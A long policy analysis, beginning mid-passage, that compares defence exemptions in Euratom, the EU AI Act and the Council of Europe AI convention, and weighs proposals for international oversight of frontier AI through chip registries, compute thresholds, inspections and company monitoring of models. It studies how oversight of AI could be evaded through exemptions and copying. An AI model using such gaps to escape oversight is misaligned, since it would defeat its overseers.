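The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, said in an interview with the newspaper *Le Dauphiné Libéré* that France had kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War, and so had "a fully sufficient stockpile" for the new warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials* (2026) quotes the passage in French and English. Mail.ru, a Russian news site that also relayed the interview, adds that the French budget already provides for the increase.

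Independent estimates support her:

| | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Stock available for weapons | About 6 tonnes | About 25 tonnes |
| Amount in 300 warheads | About 1.2 tonnes | About 5 tonnes |
| Amount left over | About 4.8 tonnes | About 20 tonnes |

On these figures, a warhead contains about 4 kilograms of plutonium and 17 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the whole stock would be enough for about 1,500 warheads. The amounts per warhead are guesses, and the panel's own 2010 estimate was closer to 5 kilograms of plutonium. The uranium stock could also be 6 tonnes smaller. Even with the higher plutonium figure and the smaller uranium stock, France would have enough for more than 1,100 warheads.

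Vautrin's claim was narrower, because she referred only to material from old warheads. If France had twice as many warheads at its Cold War peak as in 2008, it has retired roughly as many as it kept. The panel concludes that France could at least double its present arsenal. That should be ample unless Macron plans a much larger increase than he has suggested in public.

For a modest increase in warheads, the pace of plutonium processing seems more likely to limit France than the size of its stock. One of plutonium's isotopes decays into americium over time, so the CEA may have to purify old metal before shaping it into new parts, and the workshops can handle only a limited amount at a time. *Les cocottes de Valduc peuvent-elles fournir suffisamment de matières* (Cartier, 2026) discusses supply at Valduc, the CEA centre in Burgundy that makes the warheads.

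France therefore has no evident need to make more plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons, and Vautrin's answer implies that it does not plan to resume the production it ended in the 1990s. The only new production she mentioned was of tritium, for which she said Macron had launched a dedicated national programme because tritium cannot be recycled. The CEA could in fact recover the tritium that remains in an old warhead, but it would have to replace what has decayed. A larger arsenal also permanently raises the need for tritium. If France went from 290 warheads to 400, for instance, it would have to make about 38 per cent more every year just to replace what decays.

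Euratom has little influence over either source. Read literally, Article 84 might bring some of the retained plutonium under safeguards. Metal that has sat in a CEA store since the 1990s is hardly "in the course of being specially processed", and the second part of the exemption applies only if the metal is stored in a military establishment under an operational plan. But in practice France can keep inspectors away by assigning the metal to defence.

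After its 1998 defence review, Britain put its surplus plutonium under Euratom safeguards. If France had done the same with the material from its retired warheads, it could still have withdrawn that material in 2026, but inspectors would have known how much France took.

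## Military and national-security exemptions in AI law

The European Union adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2024. That September the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries that works mainly on human rights, opened a convention on AI for signature. Both the Act and the convention exempt defence and national security. These exemptions depend almost entirely on what somebody wants to use a system for, whereas Euratom's defence exemption depends partly on where a material is and what a workshop is doing to it, which an outsider could in principle observe.

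### Article 2(3) of the AI Act

The EU AI Act is largely a law about products. According to its first recital, its purpose is to improve the EU's internal market (SpringLex, 2024). The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring and policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which are large models that companies use to build many different products.

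Holistic AI's *Article 2* reproduces the EU AI Act's current text on scope, which lawmakers amended in 2026 without changing the military exemption. The Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also exempts systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. A European army can therefore buy intelligence reports produced by an AI system in Virginia without making that system subject to the Act.

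"Exclusively" has two possible readings. On the stricter one, a single civil customer would bring a system under the Act for everyone, the army included. On the other, each sale and each use counts separately, so an army's use is exempt even if hospitals run the same software. The words "in so far" favour the second reading, and recital 24 more or less settles the matter. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They do not bind anyone by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 24 deals with three situations:

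- If someone uses a military system for civil, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies to it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the law firm's copy of the text, this is so although the system began outside the Act. Whoever puts it to the new use has to make it comply.
- If a company sells one system for both military and civil purposes, the Act applies and the company has to comply, as Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, points out. The army's own use of the system stays exempt.
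- If an army adopts a system that a company sold for civil or police purposes, the army's use is exempt, whether or not it modifies the system. This is the recital's last sentence, which DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces.

The AI Act's military exemption does not depend on who operates the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, it applies to public and private entities alike, so a contractor that runs a targeting system for the army is as exempt as the army itself. Ownership also does not matter under the Jason judgment on military reactors. Conversely, France's Gendarmerie nationale belongs to the armed forces but does ordinary police work in much of the country, and its military status does not exempt that work from the Act.

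### General-purpose models

Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems" and does not mention models. The omission is probably not loose drafting, because two other paragraphs of the same article, on scientific research and on testing before release, exempt "AI systems or AI models". Article 2(1) also expressly applies the Act to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. On the wording alone, a company that sold such a model only to defence ministries would still have to write technical documentation. If the model were powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company would also have to test it and report serious incidents to the Commission.

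A ministry would have a good reply in another sentence of Article 2(3), which is not limited to AI systems and provides that the Act does not affect member states' competences over national security. The ministry could argue that the Commission would interfere with those competences by demanding the test results of a secret military model.

The literal reading seems right for a model also sold to the public, since its documentation need not reveal anything about a military customer. For a model that a company builds only for an army, a court would probably rule for the ministry. The duties are even less likely to apply to a ministry that trains a model itself and never puts it on the market, because they generally begin when a model reaches the market.

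### The negotiations and the arguments

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, exempted only exclusively military systems. Governments added national security during the negotiations. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) criticised a compromise text from Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's talks, for leaving it unclear whether the exemption covered systems that companies develop on their own initiative to sell to armies. ECNL also asked about military work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The final text resolves the first question by exempting any sale for exclusively military purposes, whoever the seller is. It does not define military purposes, so the second question is still open to argument, though a court would probably count peacekeeping by soldiers as military.

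Investigate Europe, a cooperative of journalists, reported in January 2025 that France had led the governments pressing for the national-security exemption. This would be consistent with France's intervention on Britain's side in the two military reactor cases.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives two main grounds for the exemption: Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, and public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI, particularly where lethal force is involved. The second ground is reasonable for a system that picks targets in a war, but it does little to justify exempting an intelligence agency that watches people at home in peacetime, where the law of armed conflict does not apply. Human rights law does apply, but it has no equivalent of the Act's detailed rules on testing and documentation.

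There is also a practical case for the exemption. Lawmakers wrote the Act for products that companies sell to customers, and many of its duties assume that regulators can inspect those products. An army could comply more easily with some of these duties, such as keeping logs, than with others.

ECNL argued in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) that exempting military and national-security AI from both the Act and the Council of Europe convention would leave a huge regulatory gap. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius adds that the line between military and civil AI is increasingly blurred. He also claims that the Act does not explicitly address systems with both uses, but recital 24 does, and it is fairly clear once a system's purpose is known.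 His concern about blurring is harder to answer, because the Act does not define national security and an intelligence agency may want much the same software as the police.

### *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice decided two sets of cases in which governments had cited national security to justify collecting communications data. *Privacy International* concerned a British law under which ministers could order telecoms companies to hand their customers' traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules on keeping such data. It also concerned a French law that let the intelligence services require companies to run automated analysis on their networks to look for terrorist threats.

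France and several other governments argued that Article 4(2) put these measures outside EU law. The judges disagreed, holding that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because it aims to protect national security. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, explains that EU rules apply when a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. In these cases, they did not apply to what a government does without involving a private company.

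After finding that EU law applied, the Court left governments considerable discretion. It ruled out the British bulk transfers, but it let a state order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time if the state faces a genuine and serious threat to national security and a court or independent body can review the order. It allowed the French automated analysis on similar terms, and required that a person recheck any match before the authorities act against someone.

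Here, national security can justify relaxing the rules in a particular case, but the government has to show that it does. This approach is closer to Geelhoed's proposal in the Jason case than to the total exclusion the Court adopted.

Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that Article 2(3) of the AI Act contravenes this case law and that a future ruling might bring the Act back into line with it. Such a ruling is possible but seems unlikely. The Court interpreted the exclusion in the EU's 2002 privacy directive as covering only the state's own activities, but Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity". Those words look like an attempt to prevent the same narrow reading. The 2020 judgments also stop a state from escaping EU law that would otherwise apply, but they do not oblige lawmakers to extend every new law to national security.

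The judgments matter more for the rest of EU law than for the AI Act. A company that processes personal data on an intelligence agency's orders may be exempt from the AI Act but cannot assume it is exempt from EU privacy law.

### The Council of Europe convention

The AI Act covers defence and national security in one clause, while Article 3 of the Council of Europe's (2024) AI convention treats them separately.

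A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it could choose to apply it to its intelligence agencies. The exemption is granted on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), which helps with interpretation but is not authoritative, an activity that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

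The report also limits the exemption. If a system has both security and other uses, the convention still covers the other uses. It covers regular police work too, including work against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake.

The convention has one sentence on national defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It attaches no conditions and gives states no choice. According to the explanatory report, the drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. They added that international law still covers military AI. The convention could hardly have covered defence without exceeding the organisation's mandate. The Six did not face this limit in 1957, since they were founding a new organisation and could give it whatever powers they agreed on.

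Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption". That description fits the defence clause better, but it is partly fair to the security clause because "related to" requires only a loose connection and the convention creates no inspectors to check whether a government has applied the phrase too broadly. The human rights condition adds less than it might seem to, since states are already bound by their human rights treaties, but it does prevent a government from citing the convention as permission to ignore those treaties.

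The two clauses are easy to confuse. When the European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU join the convention, it described national-security activities as "excluded from the scope", although the text only releases states from the duty to apply the convention to them.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets out four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

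The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes passages covering all four layers of the accord. None of these passages mentions military or government use, or contains an exemption. They call on each company to monitor its models "during training and deployment", whoever the customer is, which seems to include models supplied to the American armed forces.

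That makes the accord wider on paper than either European text, but it places no burden on the government. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the controls, and that nothing in the document legally compels them to change their behaviour. If the Pentagon refused to let an outside auditor see a classified system, the company could leave that system out of the audit without breaking any law. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* also criticises the accord for not setting out the government's duties and powers, though its concern is how the government might punish companies rather than how it uses AI.

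In June, Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a separate national security memorandum. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes both as signs of a more cautious approach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement, ordered by Trump that month, for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. A model used only by the armed forces has no public release, so this check might never apply to it.

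### Comparing the exemptions with Euratom's

The accord has no exemption to assess. For the others, the four questions about what is exempt, when the exemption begins, who decides and what happens on a return to civil use have these answers:

| | Euratom Treaty, Article 84 | AI Act, Article 2(3) | Convention, national security | Convention, national defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | Defence material at certain stages | Systems sold or used only for military, defence or security purposes | Activities related to protecting national security | All matters relating to national defence |
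| When it begins | When special processing starts | When someone sells or uses a system for such a purpose | When an activity relates to national security and the state chooses not to apply the convention | When a matter relates to defence |
| Who decides, and who can check | The state in practice; inspectors can take a dispute to the Court | The seller or user at first; regulators and courts can disagree | The state; its own courts and human rights courts may review it | The state; the convention provides no check |
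| Return to civil use | No clause; safeguards should resume | The Act applies, and the new user must make the system comply | The convention applies to the other uses | No clause; the convention should apply to civil uses |

The AI Act handles the return to civil use better than Euratom does, because recital 24 makes a particular person responsible for compliance. It handles the start of the exemption less well. Euratom inspectors can see from a civil plant's books that plutonium has left, but Article 2(3) does not require a company to tell a regulator when it relies on the exemption. Modulos advises that an authority can ask for a record showing that a system is used exclusively for military purposes, but the authority first has to know that the system exists.

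Better accounts would not help much, because software can be copied. A plant that sends plutonium to the army has less plutonium afterwards, but a company that gives the army a model keeps a copy, so nothing is missing from the civil side that could alert an inspector. A regulator would learn of the transfer only if the company had to declare it. The company could declare the transfer without revealing what the army does with the model, much as Bourgès-Maunoury had been willing to declare totals of fissile material.

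### A public model goes to the army and then to the police

If an American company that signed the accord sells a general-purpose model to the public in the EU, and the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the company must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, test it for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The convention applies less directly, because a state that has joined it must address the risks from private companies but can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to them or take other measures.

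A European defence ministry then pays the company to train a copy of the model on intercepted messages and travel records. The company builds the copy into a system that flags suspicious journeys near military bases. The system is exempt from the AI Act because its only purpose is defence, and the convention does not cover it either. The Act still covers the public model. It is unclear whether the Act covers the adapted copy, because Article 2(3) does not mention models but the ministry can invoke national security.

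If engineers find that the ministry's copy helps users attack computer networks, the public version may well have the same flaw. The company then has to deal with the flaw in the public version, but secrecy rules might prevent it from telling the Commission how it found out. Its promises under the accord would cover both versions, but nobody could enforce them.

Two years later the ministry lends the system to the police, who use it to look for people smugglers. Statewatch's *Cop out* found that studies for EU institutions included detecting "irregular travelling patterns" among potential police uses. Under recital 24, the Act now covers the system. It would probably be high-risk because it profiles people to detect crimes. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. Article 25 supports the recital, since it can give a provider's responsibilities to whoever gives a system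 a new, high-risk purpose.

The police therefore need to know what data the company trained the system on and how often the system is wrong. The ministry may have classified this information. If the ministry refuses to release it, the police cannot show that the system complies and should not use the system. The convention also applies to ordinary police work of this kind.

The police could try to avoid these rules by describing the work as counter-terrorism. This description would sometimes be correct, since the Court included terrorism among the threats to national security in *La Quadrature du Net*. The same software would then be exempt from the Act or covered by it depending on the case the officers were working on. Recital 24 would still require compliance for the smuggling cases, but a regulator would have to rely on the police to identify them.

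Even with the exemption, some EU law would still apply to the police in the terrorism cases. If they ordered telephone companies to supply location data for the system, the 2020 judgments would apply to the order, and a court could ask whether the threat was serious enough to justify it.

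## Proposals for an international custodian of dangerous AI

The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention set rules for AI systems but leave the systems with the companies and governments that build them. Some writers want to put the most dangerous AI under an international body. The idea gained support in mid-2023, when academics, companies, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General called for a body like the IAEA. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis (2023) replied in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the nuclear model "would not work at all well for AI".

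Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, admits that nobody had yet made a substantive proposal, and sets out to make one. Other proposals followed in 2025. They differ on whether an international body should inspect, license or hold dangerous AI.

### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Belfield's International AI Agency would cover only frontier AI, meaning the largest models trained so far. It would set safety standards, check that companies follow them, and help its members share the benefits. The checks would begin with published documents and remote monitoring. Inspectors would enter data centres only later, if states allowed it. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to settle on its model inspection agreement.

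Any state could refuse inspectors, but it would risk losing access to advanced AI chips. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state that the agency had not found compliant. These chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile for long.

The threat of losing access to chips works on countries that import them, but it would work much less well on the United States, whose companies design most chips, or on the few allies that make them. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of the United States and its allies, without China. The United States, as the strongest member, would then have the least to fear from refusing to comply. France was in a similar position because it could run its weapons programme on its own uranium.

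Belfield's chapters on the agency and the chip agreement leave open whether inspectors could enter military data centres. The IAEA's statute, which Belfield quotes, requires the IAEA to ensure that its help does not "further any military purpose". The version for AI replaces this with a duty to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI "in an unsafe or insecure manner". This neither forbids military AI nor exempts it. Leaving the question open is risky because a court may later decide it in the armed forces' favour, as happened with the Euratom Treaty.

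### A ban with American and Chinese inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes a draft treaty that would stop everyone from building AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that such AI could cause human extinction.

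The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into it:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new model. Some models close to the leading ones in mid-2025 had already used slightly more than this.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from the United States and China must be at the site and must both approve the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

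To enforce these limits, governments would register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Companies could still own their chips, but would have to keep them in declared data centres that inspectors can visit.

The draft treaty does not exempt the armed forces, but Article VII lets the treaty's technical body use less intrusive methods at sites that matter for national security, such as automated monitoring with less access for foreign inspectors. According to the commentary, armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but someone must still verify that they are not doing dangerous AI work. The draft restricts how people make models but contains little about how they use them, so an army could apparently go on using existing models to plan attacks.

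The two leading states, the United States and China, might not have to let inspectors in. Challenge inspections, which are visits to places where one party suspects a violation, need approval from an Executive Council that at first consists only of these two countries. The Council acts by consensus, so either government could seemingly block a challenge inspection of its own sites. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions.

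One clause in Article VII, however, requires owners to switch off any chips about which the technical body cannot get enough assurance. Secrecy, which works in a government's favour under Euratom, would therefore count against a government unless it used its veto. The United States and China would also keep spying on each other's data centres whatever the inspectors saw. Euratom's members were allies, and its system did not rely on such rivalry.

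### Limits inside the chips, and joint projects

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would rely less on inspection visits. It combines chip registries, licences and export controls with limits built into the hardware, so that a large cluster could shut down if it exceeded a threshold. The threshold depends on the amount of computing, not the customer, so on its face it would apply to an army too. A defence ministry that bought such chips could turn inspectors away and still face the limit. The obvious way to avoid the limit would be to order chips without it, and a government with chip companies on its territory could probably insist on that.

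*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a UN-convened agency that the United States and China would negotiate and set up by 2028. The paper also lists what a regime for computing power could certify: the amount of computing used, the model's type and size, the completion of safety tests, and the developer's declared limits on the model's use. Checking a model against its declared use would leave the same gap as Euratom's checks on uranium, since a developer that declared a military use and kept to it would pass.

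The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the boldest nuclear precedent for an international body that would hold dangerous AI itself. Under the plan, states would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues have applied the thinking behind the plan to AI.

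Plans for joint AI projects are more modest. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that cannot easily compete alone with the United States, which has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, or China, which has 15 per cent. In either project several states would jointly hold dangerous AI, but neither would be a neutral custodian. The *Blueprint* lists the members' national security among the partnership's aims, and Belfield's preferred model is the F-35 fighter development programme. The members would presumably want to use the results for defence, so the custodian would be supplying their armed forces.

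Belfield's chapters on the agency and the chip agreement do not mention Euratom, and Scher and colleagues do not include it among the precedents for their rules on chips. Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history does not discuss Euratom either. This gap is surprising because Euratom is a custodian that has had a nuclear-armed member for more than sixty years.

### The case against coexistence

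Suppose that an international body inspects civil AI while armies keep theirs outside it. The argument that this cannot work has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A custodian can give assurance only if it knows everything its members hold.
2. A military exemption hides the most dangerous things they hold.
3. The custodian's assurance therefore fails where it matters most.

No inspectorate has ever met a literal demand for complete knowledge. Iran had no military exemption, yet an Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed its secret nuclear programme in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). What a custodian needs to know depends on what it promises. The IAEA can check that German uranium stays out of weapons without knowing how much plutonium France has in its warheads.

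Partial coverage can still restrain the members it covers. If the main worry is that criminals or small states will get hold of dangerous models, an agency that inspected every civil data centre would help a good deal, even if the Pentagon stayed outside it. But this restraint depends on the other members accepting unequal treatment, which West Germany did in 1956 only because it wanted something else more.

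The reply is much weaker if the worry is superintelligence. Scher and colleagues credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built the bomb. They argue that even one such failure would be too many under a treaty on superintelligence. They also hold that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. Anyone who shares this view should accept the first premise, or something close to it. Scher and colleagues evidently do, since they refuse to exempt the military.

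It is also less clear with AI than with plutonium that the military holds the most dangerous material or systems. Governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, while private companies lead in AI. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. If an army buys a model from a company, inspectors can still examine the company's own copy.

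They may not learn much from that copy, though, if the army has removed the model's restrictions or trained it further on secret data. An exemption would also give companies a reason to move work into defence. If inspectors might stop a company's project, the company could look for a defence contract. That would put the project out of the inspectors' reach if the exemption depended on purpose, as the AI Act's does. The second premise may be only partly true today, but a broad exemption would help to make it true.

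Defenders of exemptions reply that powerful states would not join without them. France's threat not to ratify Euratom was credible, and there is no reason to think that the United States or China would be easier to persuade. But powerful states have sometimes let inspectors into military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its 193 members to destroy their chemical weapons, including any held for defence, and allows inspections in every member state. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspected each other's nuclear forces and monitored some sites round the clock.

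In both cases the governments had first decided to give up or limit the weapon. They have made no such decision about military AI. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept openness about AI in proportion to the danger they see. This seems right, and most governments do not yet see the danger as Scher and colleagues do. States can also withdraw their consent, as Russia did when it halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February.

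The need to get powerful states to join explains why exemptions exist, but a custodian that cannot see those states' most dangerous projects still cannot vouch for those projects. It may be worth having for other reasons, but it should report only what it has checked.

Some arrangements also fall between full inspection and none. A defence ministry with 5,000 chips could let inspectors count them and limit the speed of the connections between them. With 2025 methods, training a large model needs much faster connections than running one, so inspectors could tell that the ministry was not training a large model without learning what it used the chips for. The ministry would have to give up large-scale training, so this would hardly be a compromise for a government that wants to train its own military models.

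### Power without outside scrutiny

An exemption also matters to people inside the exempt country. A president can do little against domestic opponents with a nuclear warhead, but could use AI to watch them and flood the country with propaganda. Belfield warns that a national AI project would concentrate great power, which a government could misuse to undermine democracy. Belfield ranks a national project above private and allied ones for security, but worst for misuse. The two rankings are connected because the secrecy that protects a project from spies also keeps out journalists, judges and members of parliament.

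A similar concern applies to company executives. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, a private company will build superintelligence, possibly in partnership with government agencies, and that between one and ten people will control it. A defence exemption would suit such a partnership because the company would avoid outside inspectors and the head of government could use the system without having to explain it to many people.

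An international custodian could probably do little to stop a government from using AI to spy on its own citizens. Its inspectors would count chips and check training runs, not investigate whose phones the government was tapping. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, for example, would be unlikely to defend American civil liberties. That job falls to national courts and parliaments, so it matters a good deal whether an exemption from international inspection also weakens domestic oversight.

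A custodian would itself concentrate power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers, and they suggest narrow powers and multilateral control as safeguards. But their draft provides little multilateral control at first, because its Council starts with only two governments, one of them a one-party state.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

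Many critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. In the objections Hatz collects, critics argue that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. They also point out that it is digital and hard to detect, that private firms do most of the development, and that progress is fast and unpredictable. Governments also have nothing like the shared understanding of the danger that followed Hiroshima. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that the comparison may inflate expectations of how well governments can control the spread of models.

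Hatz accepts most of the differences but denies that they make the comparison useless. Writers on AI have taken a vocabulary for deterrence and arms control from nuclear history. That history shows that governments once seriously discussed radical plans such as Baruch's. It also provides warnings, and the lesson can be a way in which the two technologies differ.

This is a reasonable defence, especially of the warnings. A lesson from nuclear history applies to AI when its cause has nothing to do with physics, and a government's wish to keep its military work secret does not depend on whether that work involves nuclear material. The objection that AI is general-purpose is harder to answer. Euratom's inspectors could at least ask which plutonium was military, but the same AI chip can serve a hospital and an air force on the same day.

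There has also been only one nuclear age, as some of the works in Hatz's review concede, so nobody can test what would have happened under different rules.

### Why inspectors cannot count model weights

Inspectors can keep accounts of nuclear material because a plant that ships plutonium has less of it left, but this method doesn't work for software, which can be copied and sent while the sender keeps the original.

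A trained AI model is a set of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over five minutes. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who counts one copy on Monday and one on Friday cannot tell how many others people made in between.

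Copying undermines custody and ownership as well as accounting. An international body that took custody of a dangerous model could never be sure that it had the only copy. Even if it owned the model, as the Community owns civil plutonium, it could not use its title to recover copies it could not find. An army that returned a model to civil use could also keep a copy.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a custodian cannot secure those weights afterward. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that had used more than 10²⁴ operations. Many of these are openly available. The draft treaty would limit further training on them to 10²³ operations but would not withdraw them from circulation.

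Inspectors also know what plutonium can do, but they cannot determine a model's abilities by examining its file, and developers often discover those abilities only after training. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that there is no equivalent for AI capabilities. An "IAEA for AI" that ignored this difference would copy the agency's structure but lack the knowledge its inspections depend on.

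### Computing capacity as the countable substitute

For this reason, Belfield, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues all want to count the chips and the computing that go into a model. Chips are physical objects, and a company that ships one no longer has it. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, since both use a great deal of specialised equipment and electricity to turn a scarce input into something dangerous. Even fewer companies make the equipment for AI than for the nuclear industry. Each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

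The units are also similar. The number of operations in a training run measures the effort put into it, as separative work units measure the effort put into enrichment. The H100-equivalent weights each chip by its speed, much as the effective kilogram weights nuclear material by its strategic value.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their maximum speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, larger clusters would reach the banned level much sooner:

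| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Could other states find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |

The last column gives the judgment of Scher and colleagues. A cluster of about 1,000 chips is the difficult case because it is large enough to break the ban in under two weeks and perhaps small enough to hide.

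These numbers will change because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models, with about a third as much computing needed each year. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about a ninth as many, and the 16 chips could train it in 81 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the threshold, using tests of what models can do. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the limit would eventually reach home computers. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, a restriction much more intrusive than anything in the Euratom Treaty.

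Remote checking is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals, including Belfield's, depend on tools that governments cannot yet rely on. These include meters inside chips, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and ways to verify computing without exposing private data. Until these tools are ready, inspectors would have to be on site, which is what armed forces like least. Unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find a hidden store.

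Counting chips is also a better check on training than on use, because an existing model can do harm on hardware too weak to train it. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that nobody is using an old one dangerously. They thought in August 2025 that existing models were probably not yet capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgment will soon be out of date.

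Chips still have one clear advantage over weights when the armed forces are exempt, because the manufacturer's register shows how many it has shipped. If it shipped 10,000 chips to a defence ministry, outsiders would know roughly how much computing the ministry had, even if they could never enter the building. They could then work out an upper limit on how much training it could do in a year. This would not reassure anyone about what the ministry was doing, since by the figures above it could pass the banned level in little more than a day.

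The register would have to include military sales. If the exemption covered purchases too, inspectors who found 10,000 chips missing could not tell whether the army or a smuggler had them. A government could also meet civil demand with imported chips under inspection and give the army chips made at home, the same substitution that civil uranium imports allow. Inspectors would then have to start counting at the factories, including those that supply only the armed forces.
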